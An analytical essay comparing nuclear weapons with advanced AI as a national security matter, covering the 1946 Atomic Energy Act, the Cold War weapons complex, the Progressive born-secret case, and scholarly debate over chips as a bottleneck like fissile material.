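# Where the Comparison Between Nuclear Weapons and Advanced AI Breaks Down for National Security

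## The comparison with nuclear weapons and the question it raises

Governments have treated nuclear weapons as a matter of national security since 1945, and several now treat artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Officials, researchers and heads of AI companies often reason about AI by comparing it with nuclear weapons. Both technologies could do enormous harm, both have peaceful and violent uses, and great powers compete for the lead in both. If the comparison holds, the United States might be able to control AI by means similar to those it used to control its nuclear technology throughout the Cold War. But that control depended on government ownership of the scarce material, the plants and the information, whereas private companies build advanced AI, sell it to the public and store it as software that anyone who obtains it can copy.

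### Who compares AI with the bomb

American officials tend to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) gives two examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a similar programme to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, named the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

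Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may need something like an IAEA", as Outlook India reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, was founded in 1957 and inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman again named the agency, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards, as a model for an international forum under American leadership. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, used a nuclear comparison more narrowly in January 2026, to criticize sales of advanced chips to China. He said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) that such sales are "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

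Wright wants to win a race, Altman wants international supervision, and Amodei wants to keep a component away from a rival. Nuclear history has a precedent for each policy, so the comparison alone can't settle which one is right.

Strategists also have few alternatives to the comparison. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defends it partly on the grounds that nothing else in strategic studies covers mutual vulnerability or managing escalation in as much depth as nuclear deterrence theory. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects a less respectable motive. The story is comforting because governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War, and people who tell it talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima.

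### What there is to control

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Its developer starts with more or less random weights, runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations or in the specialized chips that perform them. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

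Controlling nuclear weapons means controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Fissile material is the classic bottleneck, a scarce input that nobody can make the technology without, so whoever controls the input controls the technology. Nonproliferation, the policy of stopping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders, has relied on that bottleneck for decades.

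### What scholars take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wrote the fullest survey of the comparison, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

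Most studies of the early nuclear years draw warnings from them, several about secrecy. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission research. Katja Grace's 2015 study, as summarized by Hatz, finds that he had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory with the same level of security would also leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. Other scholars study the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and they expect any AI proposal that would do this to meet the same reaction.

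Writers on strategy borrow nuclear concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because the others could attack its AI infrastructure. Writers on institutions often turn to the IAEA, though most also stress how poorly it would fit AI. Work on domestic regulation draws on the rules for nuclear power stations, such as the requirement that an operator show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds this last group the most hopeful, which makes sense because a power station is already a licensed commercial product.

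The same scholars concede that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. It is software with no physical form, it changes faster, private industry dominates it, and outsiders can hardly verify what a developer is doing. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Several of them would therefore control chips as states control fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, who develop that idea, accept that chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they give off no radiation, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

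Hatz mainly finds that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It supplies a vocabulary, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right, but her search included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to recommend something about AI, so the review mostly describes people who already found the comparison worthwhile. She also separates these uses from directly transferring a policy, which does require close similarity. Direct transfer is what matters for national security, because a government that wants to copy Cold War controls needs to know whether they would work for AI.

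### Three differences that bear on security

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in who owns them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material and the plants that produced it the property of the American state, whereas AI came out of companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In September 2026, executives of three companies warned the UN Security Council about AI, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Tooze adds money as another difference, repeating a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Investors have since staked so much on AI that a government that restrains it must deal with them as well as with the engineers.

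The second difference is that a bomb requires scarce material, while an AI model is a file that can be copied. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a routine visit. Even a secret test leaves evidence. After the Soviet Union exploded its first device in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there is little hope of equivalent evidence for the first superintelligent AI. Copying a model's weights leaves no such trace. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can prevent its spread, and a user can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training on dangerous data. They do see an important similarity in that training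 an advanced model requires finite physical inputs, namely chips. Probably the largest open question about the comparison is whether chips can serve the same role in controlling AI that uranium serves in controlling nuclear weapons.

Nuclear technology and AI also differ in how widely they are used. Nuclear fission has a few civilian uses, but the weapon matters most to relations between states. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with applications in almost every trade. Controls on enriched uranium inconvenience a small industry, while controls on AI models could affect hospitals, software firms, banks and students, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons.

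### The case against the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), two specialists in military technology, turn the last two differences into a general argument. They write that the nonproliferation regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel only works if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They don't think chips qualify. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite tight controls, competitors can learn to make their own in time, and better algorithms get more out of existing hardware.

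Horowitz and Kahn add that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to binary, since even a crude old bomb changes how others treat the state that has it. The value of AI rises gradually with performance. A model slightly behind the best is still good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, so denying a rival the best model achieves much less than denying it a first bomb. They would govern AI through standards for particular uses, following the example of the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization.

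Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on how capable AI becomes. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give its first owner a lasting advantage and restore the binary effect, though in June 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will give their third point little weight, while the point about inputs depends separately on what happens to chips.

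Gibbons, writing fifteen months later, considers AI a serious security threat but still thinks the nuclear comparison is misleading. She grants that it helpfully draws attention to how much depends on one person, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide about as freely to release a model. But a launch kills directly and at once, whereas a released model does damage later, through the many people who use it maliciously. She cites two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons hold "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability. This may be the most important objection for security policy, because nuclear command and control governs a short chain of people who can fire a weapon, and no such chain exists after a model is publicly released.

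### Was the nuclear line ever clean?

Critics of the comparison often say that nuclear technology has a sharp boundary between peaceful and military use. In a strong version of this argument, Klyman and Piliero write that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that those two processes have no peaceful purpose. AI models have no similar boundary, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

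The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, objects to the first half of this in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She observes that most proliferation crises involved opposing views of where the line lay. States drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and chose instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. She is also wary of the story that Hiroshima shocked the world into controlling nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop the spread of the bomb, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

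Röhrlich has the stronger argument about the history. France has long reprocessed spent fuel for its power stations, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can go on to enrich it for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero's own evidence supports her, since they mention American energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich. The line between civilian and military use consists of those promises, so the lack of a natural boundary in AI doesn't prove that control is impossible. But nuclear negotiators had something to measure, such as a percentage of enrichment or a weight of plutonium, and a place to send inspectors. A negotiated line for AI would need a substitute for both.

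### The thesis and the five questions

Together, these differences suggest that securing AI would require institutions that reach further into civilian life than those of the Cold War did. A state can protect nuclear weapons by guarding its own plants and staff and by tracking the rare metal the weapons need. With AI it has neither advantage, so it has to deal with private laboratories, chip dealers and their customers, and perhaps eventually with anyone who downloads or publishes a file.

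This could turn out to be wrong. Chips may prove a good enough bottleneck to keep the controls narrow. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that ordinary standards will do for most of AI, in which case nobody needs a security regime of that size. Or the Cold War controls may have cut deeper into private life than people remember, which would raise the bar for calling anything "further". Reach therefore needs a definition that applies to both periods. Here it means how far a security control extends into civilian life, judged by five questions:

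1. What does the control cover? It may be a material, a machine, a piece of information, a finished product or something a person does.
2. Who holds that thing: the state, a handful of contractors, or companies and the public at large?
3. How many people and firms does the control touch, including those who pose no danger?
4. Does it act before the fact or after? A licence requirement stops an act in advance, while a criminal penalty answers one that has already happened.
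5. On what legal authority does it rest, and who can review it? A statute with an appeal to the courts differs a great deal from an official's letter that takes effect at once.

IAEA inspections cover nuclear material in the civil plants and research reactors of states without nuclear weapons. The operators hold the material, and few people outside the industry ever notice an inspector. Inspectors aim to detect any diversion of material before it is used to make a bomb, and their authority comes from the agency's statute and from agreements that governments have signed. Despite this narrow scope, Afina and Lewis judge the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. The scope could stay narrow because nuclear material is rare and leaves traces.

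The five answers can't be combined into a single score. One rule may impose a light burden on millions of people, apply only after the fact and allow appeal to a court, while another stops a dozen firms in advance with no review. Which reaches further is a matter of judgement, and depends partly on whether one worries more about how many people a control covers or how much power it gives the officials who run it.

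## State ownership of the bomb: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

For a year after Hiroshima, the US Army kept running the nuclear programme through the wartime organization that had built the first bombs. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress handed the programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material and of nearly every plant that could produce it.

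Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a milder first draft of the Act, written by Senator Brien McMahon in December 1945, that would have left basic nuclear research free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. Then, early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. Congress concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, and put all three under tight control. Quist thinks scientists accepted this more easily because wartime secrecy had already covered many employees of universities and private companies for the first time.

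This history bears on the dispute over whether the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology were ever clearly separate. The legislators of 1946 tried to separate them in research, could not, and gave the state control of both. This was feasible because the government had just built the whole industry in secret and had few private owners to buy out.

### What the state took

The Act's central rule made all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later, the property of the Commission. Previous owners received compensation and could, with permission, keep the material in the laboratory. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer fissile material without authorization, to import or export it, or to take part in producing it abroad. The Act's definition of fissile material covered plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the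 Commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction, so the Commission could extend public ownership to a new substance without going back to Congress.

The Act also barred private ownership of facilities for producing fissile material, except research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Building or selling such a facility, or an important part designed for one, required a licence. The Commission could make atomic weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and nobody else could make them without the Commission's authorization.

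Congress regulated ore less strictly. Prospectors could still look for uranium and companies could own mines, but once the ore had left the ground, nobody could sell, receive or export more than a trivial amount without a licence. The Commission could guarantee a price, demand reports, requisition supplies or condemn land that contained deposits. Its inspectors could examine private land for deposits without the owner's consent, but they needed consent to start exploratory work.

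### Inventions, licences and loyalty

The patent rules intruded further on private life than the rules on material. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and paid compensation for those it revoked. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose, even if it had other uses, had sixty days to send the Commission a full description or apply for a patent. This duty applied to every inventor in the country, including those who had never worked for the government. Patents on civilian uses survived in a weaker form. If the Commission judged that an invention essential to atomic energy should be widely available, it and its licensees could use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them.

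Industrial use of atomic energy also required a licence. Before issuing the first licence for each kind of use, the Commission had to prepare a report on the likely social, economic and international effects. The president sent the report to Congress, and the Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. The Commission also could not license an activity that produced fissile material in the process, outside a narrow exception for research. An ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor always produces some plutonium, so the rule effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power. Congress also instructed the Commission to refuse licences that might foster a private monopoly.

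The Act also restricted who could work with nuclear secrets. Except in emergencies, the Commission could not hire anyone until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors and licensees had to agree in writing not to give employees access to Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and material, until the FBI had investigated them and the Commission had approved them. Wartime staff could keep working while the FBI worked through the backlog. A private company's choice of engineers for secret work therefore depended partly on the government's judgement of their associations.

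Breaking the rules on material, plants or weapons carried up to five years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if the offender aimed to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress balanced these powers with several checks. The five commissioners needed Senate confirmation and had to keep a joint committee of eighteen members of Congress currently informed about everything they did. Courts could review the Commission's actions under the ordinary law of administrative procedure. An owner who thought the compensation for seized property was too low received half of it at once and could sue for more.

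### Why one bottleneck was enough

Public ownership of fissionable material made the rest of the system manageable because no one could build a bomb without that material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. To concentrate that isotope, American engineers pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in some of the largest buildings in the country. Making plutonium took a reactor and a chemical plant that could dissolve intensely radioactive fuel by remote control. Even with stolen drawings of these plants, a country would have to build them before it could make a bomb.

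The government could therefore leave much in private hands, including most uranium milling, since neither the ore nor the oxide made from it could explode. By the end of 1956, twelve mills were turning American ore into concentrated uranium oxide, and private companies owned and had financed all but one of them, according to the *Twenty-first Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1957). The Commission also distributed radioactive by-products to hospitals and laboratories, and small amounts of fissile material to researchers, on condition that no applicant received enough for a weapon.

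The Commission had few producers to watch at the dangerous stage. The United States had three large enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, and made plutonium at two main sites, Hanford in Washington state and Savannah River in South Carolina. The president decided each year how much fissile material to produce. The armed forces were the only customer for the weapons, so the Commission didn't have to screen millions of buyers or worry about what they might do with the product.

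Government ownership kept fissile material from private Americans and from foreigners who might have bought it in the United States, but it couldn't prevent another large state from building the same kinds of plants. The Soviet Union had its own uranium and industry, along with some stolen American designs, and it tested a bomb three years after the Act became law.

### The complex at its height

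In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr argued that building an atomic bomb would require making the whole country "one huge factory", and he later remarked to Edward Teller, a fellow physicist, that the Americans had done just that. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996) recounts this story and describes the weapons complex they built, which had 16 major facilities at its peak and made tens of thousands of warheads. By the mid-1990s the country had spent about $300 billion, in 1995 dollars, on nuclear weapons research, production and testing.

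Bohr's factory was still small compared with the country. The Commission and its contractors employed 115,241 people in November 1956, fewer than one in five hundred American workers. In the late 1980s, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the workforce that produced warheads at about 90,000, in government-owned facilities spread over 13 states and 3,900 square miles.

Based on the size of the workforce, a reasonable guess is that about 100,000 people needed security clearance at any one time. Every Commission employee needed it, as did every contractor employee who saw Restricted Data. Some of the 115,241 workers were in construction and probably saw very little of that data, but 1,145 permits allowed outside organizations and individuals to see classified technical information, and their staff needed clearance too. The total over the years must have been much higher, because 32 of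 the main contractors had monitored nearly 200,000 workers for radiation in little more than nine years.

The complex took a much larger share of the country's electricity and metals than of its workforce. According to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb, the Commission used 6.7 per cent of American electricity by 1957, mostly to push gas through the enrichment plants. Building the new plants also took more than 11 per cent of the country's annual nickel production and about a third of its stainless steel. *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, an article that draws on records of power generation, finds "grossly in error" the claim that wartime Oak Ridge alone consumed a seventh of the nation's electricity. That claim comes from the autobiography of an officer who helped run the Manhattan Project.

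Estimates of the capital involved differ as well. Rhodes puts the Commission's investment at almost $9 billion by 1955, more than that of General Motors, the two largest steelmakers and several other large industrial companies combined. The Commission reported about $6.8 billion at the end of 1956, before depreciation. The lower figure is probably safer, and even that was an enormous concentration of public property.

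For a small number of people, the state's control extended well beyond their jobs, because the Commission was landlord to their whole town. It sold no houses in Oak Ridge to their occupants until 1956, and had sold 723 by the end of that year. In New Mexico, it administered all the land in Los Alamos County, home of the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

### A monopoly run by contractors

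The government owned the plants, but contractors did most of the work. In late 1956, contractor employees operating the complex outnumbered Commission employees by about fourteen to one, up from eight to one six years earlier.

The contractors included some of the best-known companies in American industry. Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record* (1952) names General Electric as the operator of the Hanford plutonium plant. The superintendent who described the Oak Ridge enrichment plant to army officers in *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Jordan, 1967) worked for Union Carbide, a chemical company. Du Pont, another chemical company, ran Savannah River, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. These relationships could last for decades. Brookings' *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Production and Naval Nuclear Propulsion Complex* lists Westinghouse at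 one naval reactor site from 1948 to 1998.

"Monopoly" is therefore slightly misleading. The state had a monopoly on the product and on decisions about it, but not on the skill, management or labour, for which it depended on companies that could, at least in principle, decline to renew their contracts. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission owned both the fissile material an operating contractor produced and the building where it was produced. The contractor had to report on its work, admit inspectors frequently, follow the Commission's security rules and ask permission before subcontracting any of the work. Union Carbide could enrich uranium for years without owning any of it, and couldn't sell it or decide to make more because demand was strong.

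Nuclear contractors and AI companies both employ scarce experts and do work with military value. The most important difference is that a company that trains a frontier model owns it, sets its price and chooses its buyers. Congress withheld those powers from nuclear contractors such as Union Carbide. In 1946 the government only had to avoid giving the powers away, but to gain the same position over AI, it would have to take them from firms that already have them.

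### Private reactors, then private fuel

Strict public ownership lasted eight years. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and own nuclear reactors under licence, mainly to generate electricity. The government kept title to the fuel, which the companies had to lease.

Private reactor owners therefore operated in an odd market. The Commission supplied their enriched uranium and set the price of both that fuel and the plutonium their reactors made from some of it. In November 1956 it announced a charge of about $16 per gram of uranium-235 in 20 per cent enriched fuel. For plutonium, it offered foreign reactor owners $12 a gram and promised Americans the same for the year after June 1962. The price it guaranteed to Americans before then was classified.

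In 1964, Congress ended mandatory government ownership of special nuclear material. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the government would keep the necessary control. The text of the repeal, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, extinguishes the title that the United States had held by statute. After a transition that ended in 1973, owners of power reactors had to own their fuel and could no longer lease it from the government. The closing sections of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) kept the Commission responsible for security, health and safety.

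The government kept control of enrichment, the bottleneck, even after this change. From 1969 a utility could buy its own uranium and pay the Commission to enrich it in the government's plants. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*, a commercial operator leased the Paducah plant only in 1993, and the facilities went back to the department after operations ceased in 2013. So for nearly three decades American companies could own enriched uranium while the state held the means of making it. Licences, inspections and careful accounting could replace government ownership of the material as long as the government controlled the hardest step. This period is probably a better model than 1946 for using chips to control AI, because private ownership and tight security worked together.

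### How far the system reached

The controls of 1946 affected few Americans directly, although their breadth alone makes them look more intrusive than most proposals for AI. They covered materials, machines, weapons, information and inventions, but the government already held nearly everything that mattered, and a few dozen large contractors did most of the work. Most Americans could live through the whole Cold War without applying for a nuclear licence or meeting anyone who had. Beyond the workforce of about 115,000, the rules affected miners, mill owners, reactor companies and some researchers.

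The system worked mostly by prevention, through prohibitions, licences and background checks backed by heavy criminal penalties. It rested on a detailed statute, and both Congress and the courts could examine what the Commission did, although secrecy must often have made this harder. Control over the people inside the system was severe and could extend to their friendships and the houses they lived in. The system did not require authority over ordinary commerce, with the clear exceptions of the duty to report inventions and the restrictions on information, which applied even to people with no government contract.

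### Restraint or luck

Scholars disagree about why the American state did not grow even larger during the Cold War, and about whether it stayed small in any meaningful sense. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg (2000) attributes its limited growth mainly to American suspicion of government. A garrison state organizes its whole society for war, and many people in the late 1940s feared that the United States would become one. Friedberg studies how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, he argues, officials seriously considered policies that would have required a stronger and more intrusive state, but ended up with something weaker. The separation of powers gave opponents many chances to block a plan, and a widespread belief in limited government, shared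 by many senior officials, made "statist" a damaging label.

Friedberg says the state grew, but much less than it could have and less than many influential people thought survival required. The Atomic Energy Act only partly fits this account. The use of contractors and the retreat from public ownership in 1954 and 1964 look like the compromises he describes. But in 1946 Congress nationalized a whole technology, under the same constitution and with the same suspicion of government. Legislators evidently set aside their anti-statism when they were frightened enough and few private owners stood to lose.

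In *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) comes to almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that the bomb transformed the constitution by giving the president a model for secret, unaccountable power, which then spread to the rest of national security. His critic John Coffey (2011) quotes him as writing that executive power since the Second World War "has basically been" bomb power. According to an unfriendly review in Publishers Weekly, he blames the bomb for swollen armed forces, unaccountable spy agencies, an elaborate system of state secrecy, overseas bases and a permanent state of near-emergency.

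Coffey objects that Wills makes one cause explain everything. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*, found a series of factual mistakes in the book's first 26 pages. The 1946 Act is also weaker support for Wills's thesis than it may seem. In a review for the London Review of Books, Stephen Holmes writes that Congress used it to grant the president "unsupervised authority over the bomb", quoting the phrase "for such use as he deems". But that phrase comes from a clause on when the president may have weapons or material delivered to the armed forces. As The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, the law deals with making and holding the weapons and sets no formal rule for using them. The president's sole authority to launch must therefore have come from somewhere else.

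Even so, Wills addresses a question that Friedberg mostly sets aside. Friedberg asks how much the state took from society, and he says at the outset that he isn't mainly concerned with the government's internal organization or the Cold War's effects on law and politics. Wills asks how much power ended up with a few officials. A system can take little from society and still concentrate power, as the nuclear one probably did by leaving most citizens alone while giving one person the means to destroy cities.

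Friedberg also answers a rival explanation that matters more for AI. The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested that nuclear weapons allowed the state to stay weak, because they were so destructive that a government could deter its enemies without mobilizing its whole society. Friedberg replies that the technology left room for choice and points to the Soviet Union, which had the same weapons and a far more intrusive state.

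The Soviet example shows that nuclear technology didn't force any government to be restrained, but not that restraint would have been enough if the technology had been different. The United States could settle for a narrow system of controls because such a system could control the material. If AI has no equally good bottleneck, the same political resistance might still keep the controls narrow, but they might no longer work.

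## Secret by law from the start: the Progressive case of 1979

The Atomic Energy Act was most likely to affect ordinary citizens through its control of information. In 1946 Congress defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to produce power. The 1954 Act added the design of weapons. Neither version exempted information that a private person had worked out alone.

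Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, and the government normally has to own or control it first. Restricted Data requires no such decision. Quist explains that anything fitting the definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, and officials can only decide whether to release it. Lawyers call such information born secret, or born classified. A physicist can work out a weapon design at home without committing a crime, but it is a crime to pass the design on with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so or to help a foreign nation. Quist adds that the physicist might not be allowed to keep the design without a security clearance.

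The doctrine rests on the assumption that a discovery about atomic energy could be so important that the state must control it before any official has looked at it. The doctrine was also convenient, because for many years nearly all American atomic information originated in the Manhattan Project or the Commission's own facilities, so it rarely applied to privately developed ideas. By contrast, companies developed much of the technology for conventional weapons and then offered it to the government, which had to take a deliberate step to classify it. AI research is much closer to this pattern.

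### Morland's article

Before 1979 the government could usually restrict nuclear publishing and research by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium at the Commission's request. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, was the first to refuse and end up in court.

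Its writer, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and thought secrecy kept the public from taking them seriously. He also hoped to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. At a law school symposium, Morland (2005) described how he had pieced together the general design of the hydrogen bomb. He questioned a physics seminar in Alabama, compared two encyclopedia articles and interviewed five prominent experts, none of whom both knew the secret and helped him. The magazine gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made bomb components. A chance remark by a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos gave him the idea that tied his findings together. Morland used no classified documents, but the usual description of his material as "public sources" leaves out how much he relied on conversations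 with insiders.

The government learned of the article after the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent Morland's drawings to a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who forwarded them to Washington. The judge, Warren (1979), described what happened next in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrets, received the full article with a letter from Day asking it to verify the technical details. Officials asked the magazine not to publish, then offered to help rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order.

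Two weeks later, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government's theory was unusual because it did not require showing that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The government only had to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act required.

### The judge's reasoning

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a free press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed a very narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam.

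Warren therefore had to explain why Morland's article was different. Bethe, who had had several sentences cut from his own article in 1950, swore on the government's behalf that the public literature did not contain the design concepts Morland described. The defence's experts disagreed. After reading the affidavits, Warren found that the article contained concepts he could not find in the public literature, and held that choosing and combining scattered facts takes skill and can produce something new. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because the work requires a large industry and many scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country some time. He noted that French physicists had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, and that nobody caught the mistake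 for about a year.

He distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. They were history, three to twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason to fear their publication, except that it might be embarrassing. And no specific statute prohibited publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act directly covered Morland's article.

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court or legislature could repair that. A wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he compared publishing them to publishing troop movements in wartime.

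This argument is weaker than it sounds. Warren never estimated how likely the catastrophe was, and if the possible harm is extinction or something near it, almost any probability will justify suppressing a magazine article. He also found that the damage would be direct and immediate, which is hard to reconcile with his own statement that a foreign government would still need years of work and an entire industry. He even concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction without any statute. An official who wanted to suppress research on superintelligence would find the same reasoning very attractive.

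Warren was uneasy about this. The Federation of American Scientists had warned him in a brief that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict, and urged both sides to settle. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. When the offer failed, he issued a preliminary injunction.

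### Publication elsewhere

The defendants declined security clearances, so their lawyers could see the secret evidence but couldn't discuss it with them. When the magazine later asked Warren to lift the injunction, his reply was classified and the defendants could not read it, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment.

Meanwhile, other people looked for the secret. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons laboratory's report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library, and mailed copies to newspapers. The government argued that readers would need Morland's article to understand the report, and the injunction stayed in force for another four months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department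 of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, as MTSU recounts. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, sent another senator his own account of how the bomb worked. One newspaper published it and several more threatened to.

The government then declared the case moot and dropped it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 1 October 1979, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. A month later it printed a full page of corrections, because Morland had learned from the released court papers that several ideas the government had fought to suppress were wrong.

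The injunction delayed one article by about six months and probably drew far more attention to the subject than a magazine with some 40,000 readers could have. Any harm from publication is harder to judge, but the more important control, on fissile material, stayed in place.

### How seldom officials have used the power

The government has rarely applied the doctrine to private inventions. On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy classified information about SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that Australian scientists had developed in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) that the government had not used the Act this way in more than twenty years. Aftergood (2007), in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, called the case "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy.

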